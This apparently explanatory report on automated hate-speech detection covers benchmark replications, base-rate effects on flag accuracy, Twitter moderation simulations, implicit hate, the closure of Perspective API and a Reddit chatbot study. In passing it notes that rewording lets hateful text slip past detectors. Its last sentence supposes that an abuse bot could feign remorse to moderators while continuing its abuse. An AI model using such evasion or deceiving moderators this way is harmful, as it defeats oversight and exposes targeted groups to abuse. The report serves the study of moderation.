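The replication cannot show whether detectors recognise hate speech from the newest OpenAI models, because those models wrote none. Becker and colleagues say that detectors do worse on GPT-5 than on GPT-3.5, but the only mistake a detector can make on their GPT-5-nano answers is to flag harmless text as hate speech.

Scores also varied by target group. On machine-written text, Perspective's F1 score ranged from 0.667 for gay people to 0.933 for Christians. On human comments, it ranged from 0.619 for migrant workers to 0.847 for bisexual people, so the groups Perspective handles worst in one kind of text don't predict those it handles worst in the other. GPT-5-mini's scores also varied when Becker and colleagues compared it with the original human labels, with 0.754 for Asian people, 0.761 for Black people and 0.959 for Christians.

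Part of the cause is that detectors react to the names of groups. Shen and colleagues measured which words most influenced three detectors, and "gay" came first for all of them. Someone who writes happily about being gay may therefore be wrongly flagged. Becker and colleagues report many such errors, but their count of 595 Perspective flags for gay people is probably a mistake, because it exceeds the number of answers about any one group in either data set.

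### Newer detectors and older ones

OpenAI has replaced the moderation model that Shen and colleagues tested. In the replication, the old and new models both scored 0.838 on the original answers, which had human labels. On the new answers, the new model scored 0.891, the highest of any detector in the results table. But GPT-5-mini, another OpenAI model, labeled those answers, so the high score may simply reflect similar criteria for what counts as hateful.

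An updated version of Detoxify seems to have improved more, from 0.730 to 0.811. But Becker and colleagues chose each detector's threshold to give the best score on the same answers, which a platform cannot do with posts it has not yet seen. The teams also appear to have calculated F1 differently. Shen and colleagues averaged the scores for hateful and non-hateful text, while the replication's figures mostly match the score for hateful text alone. Small changes between the two studies are therefore not good evidence of progress.

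GPT-5-mini, given a definition and some examples, scored 0.865 on the original answers, slightly above TweetHate's 0.844 in the replication. It caught more of the hate speech than TweetHate but also raised more false alarms. Deliberate rewording sharply lowers detection by every detector the two teams tried it on, and OpenAI's newer model is only slightly less affected than the old one.

### Why most flags can be wrong

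Nearly half of the HateBench answers are hateful, but hate speech is rare on a real platform, so a detector with the same error rates would be wrong in a larger share of its flags there. For example, if 1% of a million posts are hateful, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag 9,000 hateful posts and 49,500 harmless ones, so only about 15% of its flags would be right.

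The table applies the same imaginary detector to three mixtures of posts.

| Share of posts that are hateful | Correct flags per million posts | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46% (as in HateBench) | 414,000 | 27,000 | 94% |
| 1% (the illustration) | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| 0.29% (Twitter in 2022) | 2,610 | 49,855 | 5% |

The 5% false alarm rate is not especially pessimistic, since TweetHate's precision and recall in HateBench imply that it wrongly flagged about 8.5% of the non-hateful answers. Detectors probably wrongly flag ordinary posts less often, because most don't mention an identity group.

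The 0.29% comes from Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*. They collected every public tweet from one day in September 2022. Trained native speakers then labeled a sample of 540,000 tweets in eight languages. No detector had both high precision and high recall at any threshold. GPT-5.1 caught most of the hate speech only by also flagging a lot of harmless text. Many false alarms were offensive tweets that did not attack a protected group, and others quoted hate speech without endorsing it.

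The same detectors were much better at ranking posts. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. In a million tweets, that would mean about 1,450 hateful ones among the top 32,000. A moderator who read only those would find one hateful tweet in every 22, compared with one in 345 when reading at random. This is tedious but feasible, whereas automatically deleting all 32,000 would remove mostly legitimate speech.

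Tonneau and colleagues simulated such a system, in which people reviewed the tweets that scored highest on a combination of hatefulness and early engagement. At the staffing levels Twitter had reported, it prevented only 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets on average. Preventing 80% of that engagement in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. The researchers conclude that the main obstacle is financial rather than technical. To estimate costs, they assumed a wage of $20 an hour, adjusted for local prices, and a slower review process than platforms probably use.

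A second program can do some of the reviewing. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, the company uses small, fast classifiers to find material about subjects such as biology or self-harm, then has a slower reasoning model examine what they find. In the illustration with 1% hateful posts, a second detector with the same error rates would keep 8,100 correct flags and 2,475 false ones from the 58,500 flagged posts, so about 77% of the remaining flags would be right. This assumes the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, and the gain is much smaller if both misjudge posts that contain swearing.

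### Polite hate and neglected languages

Implicit hate leads the reader to a hostile conclusion without insults or threats. A post might argue calmly that a town has a duty to protect its children, then present one religious group as the danger. In *SoftHateBench*, Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) tested detectors on 4,745 such texts about 28 groups. They generated the texts from openly hateful posts and kept the hostile position. The average detection score fell from 76.8 for explicit hate to 21.2 for the subtlest versions.

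Some of this drop comes from the test's design, because Su and colleagues kept only texts that had passed a safety filter. But detection improved significantly when they gave the detectors the unstated steps of the argument, so at least part of the difficulty was working out what the text implied.

Even with a better detector, a platform would have to decide what to do with posts that express hate implicitly. Many comply with its written rules, and some resemble ordinary arguments about immigration or religion. A system sensitive enough to catch them would probably also flag posts by people who aren't hostile to the targeted group. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises a review of 56 studies, only 30.4% of which fully addressed implicit hate.

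Detection is also weaker in languages with little training data. In the Twitter study, detectors did particularly badly in non-European languages. In the simulation, about 1,000 moderators were enough to prevent most engagement with hate in German, but Arabic needed at least ten times as many for a similar result, partly because of the number of posts and partly because the Arabic detector ranked them less well. At the reported staffing levels, Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese were effectively unmoderated.

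Becker and colleagues also cite tests in Southeast Asian languages in which detectors failed most often on slang and implicit hate. Someone who uses a language model to write abuse does not face the same shortage of data if the model already writes the language well. A general-purpose model may help detect abuse for the same reason, but GPT-5.1's many false alarms show that knowing a language is not enough to detect abuse accurately.

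### Looking at accounts instead of texts

A platform can also judge an account by its behaviour over time. Suppose a bot posts 20 hateful messages and an ordinary user posts 20 harmless ones. A detector that catches 90% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones would flag the bot about 18 times and the user about once. If the detector's mistakes were independent, the chance of it flagging the ordinary user ten times or more would be about one in 90 million.

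A detector's mistakes about an account are not independent. Someone who often swears at friends or writes about being gay could be falsely flagged every day. An account's record is therefore stronger evidence when it includes signals unrelated to wording, such as when the account posts, how fast, and whether it shares a connection or schedule with others. Users of 4chan became suspicious of Yannic Kilcher's bots mostly because of such signals.

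These signals don't depend on language, and they can reveal a campaign even when each message is polite. They should work best against groups of accounts that act together, and less well against one person who harasses another. Automation doesn't prove abuse, since many automated accounts post weather reports or train times.

Human abusers can be hard to identify from their posting history too. According to research cited in a 2026 experiment with Reddit users, more than two-thirds of the accounts that post extremely toxic comments do so only occasionally and mostly take part in good faith. A system that acts only on repeated abuse would miss much of the abuse from these accounts, but banning them after a single comment would also remove a lot of normal conversation.

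Twitter rarely acted against accounts for hate speech. Five months after the sampled day, it had suspended 8.4% of the users who posted hateful tweets, and about 80% of those tweets were still online. Hateful tweets were barely more likely to disappear than neutral ones, while scam tweets were 29 percentage points more likely. Twitter could therefore enforce some rules at scale, but the study does not show whether it caught scams by their text or by the behaviour of the accounts. Neither the Twitter study nor HateBench measured the error rates of account-based detection, so its advantages here are inferred.

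### What replaces Perspective

Google is closing Perspective API at the end of December 2026. Jigsaw says demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen, and it is not offering direct help with moving to another service. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, and *The New York Times* was among the publishers that used it.

Platforms have several alternatives but no exact replacement. Staff at Discourse recommend that forums switch to the company's own plugin, which uses general language models. Other new tools label posts according to a platform's written rules, so a forum for cancer patients and a forum for boxing fans can use the same model with different standards. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two open-weight models of this type. In May 2026 the company Zentropi released another, CoPE-B-A4B. ROOST, a non-profit organisation that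 supports open-source safety tools, says it is fast and cheap enough for large platforms. However, OpenAI acknowledges that traditional classifiers trained on large data sets can still be more accurate, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*.

Researchers have a harder problem because they need a measurement that stays the same. Hartmann and colleagues found 223 papers that had used Perspective. Of these, 83 compared other systems with it, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 to measure online discussion, and 29 to filter training data. Detoxify is free and open, but it was trained on Jigsaw's data and so reflects much of Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18.

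OpenAI's moderation service is free too, but Hartmann and colleagues object that the company can change the underlying model while keeping the same name. Becker and colleagues avoided this by specifying a dated version, though OpenAI could still withdraw it. Researchers can keep the same weights for open-weight models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, but these models follow a written policy, so the results depend on its wording.

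Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no existing classifier has both a reproducible version and a clear, tested account of what it measures. They want Jigsaw to release its models and annotation guidelines, and research societies to set up a permanent body to maintain a successor. Meta set a precedent in 2022 when it handed Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models, to the non-profit MLCommons instead of shutting it down.

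### Talking to people who post toxic comments

Detection usually leads to removing a post or banning its author. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried having a chatbot talk with the author instead. They worked with the moderators of seven large Reddit communities between August 2023 and April 2024. When moderators or their tools had removed a comment and Perspective also scored it as highly toxic, the researchers invited its author to talk to the chatbot. About 12% agreed, giving 893 unpaid participants.

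The researchers randomly assigned participants to a chatbot or to a control group that had agreed to take part but received no conversation. The chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 and later GPT-4. In the first wave, the bots asked people why they had written the removed comment. One version then told stories to encourage empathy, another referred to the community's rules, and a third had no set style. Many participants found these bots condescending. In the second wave, the bots asked more general questions, about what makes an online conversation productive or something the person had done online and was not proud of.

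The gentler approach led to better conversations. People reflected on their behaviour in 34% of conversations, up from 12%, and were hostile towards the bot in 11%, down from 29%. But fewer people accepted the invitation, about 9% compared with 20% in the first wave, so the second group may have been more cooperative from the start.

Foote and colleagues found no significant difference between any version of the chatbot and the control group on any measure of what people did afterwards, and combining the versions did not change this. They compared the average toxicity of each person's comments, and the share that were toxic, in the four weeks before and after the removal. They also checked whether moderators removed more of the person's comments and, in the second wave, whether Reddit suspended the account.

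One possible reason is that people who had been more toxic before the experiment were more likely to have hostile conversations. Those who reflected may have seldom posted abuse anyway, which left little room for improvement. Others may have meant what they said but not managed to change a habit after a chat that typically had only three messages from each side.

Everyone in the experiment, including the control group, had already had a comment removed, so it tested whether a conversation adds anything to removal and did not directly test whether conversation could replace it. The models it used are now old, and a longer programme or a newer chatbot might do better. For machine-written abuse, the platform would also have to reach the person who runs the bot. If the bot answered the invitation itself, it could express remorse convincingly and keep posting abuse.
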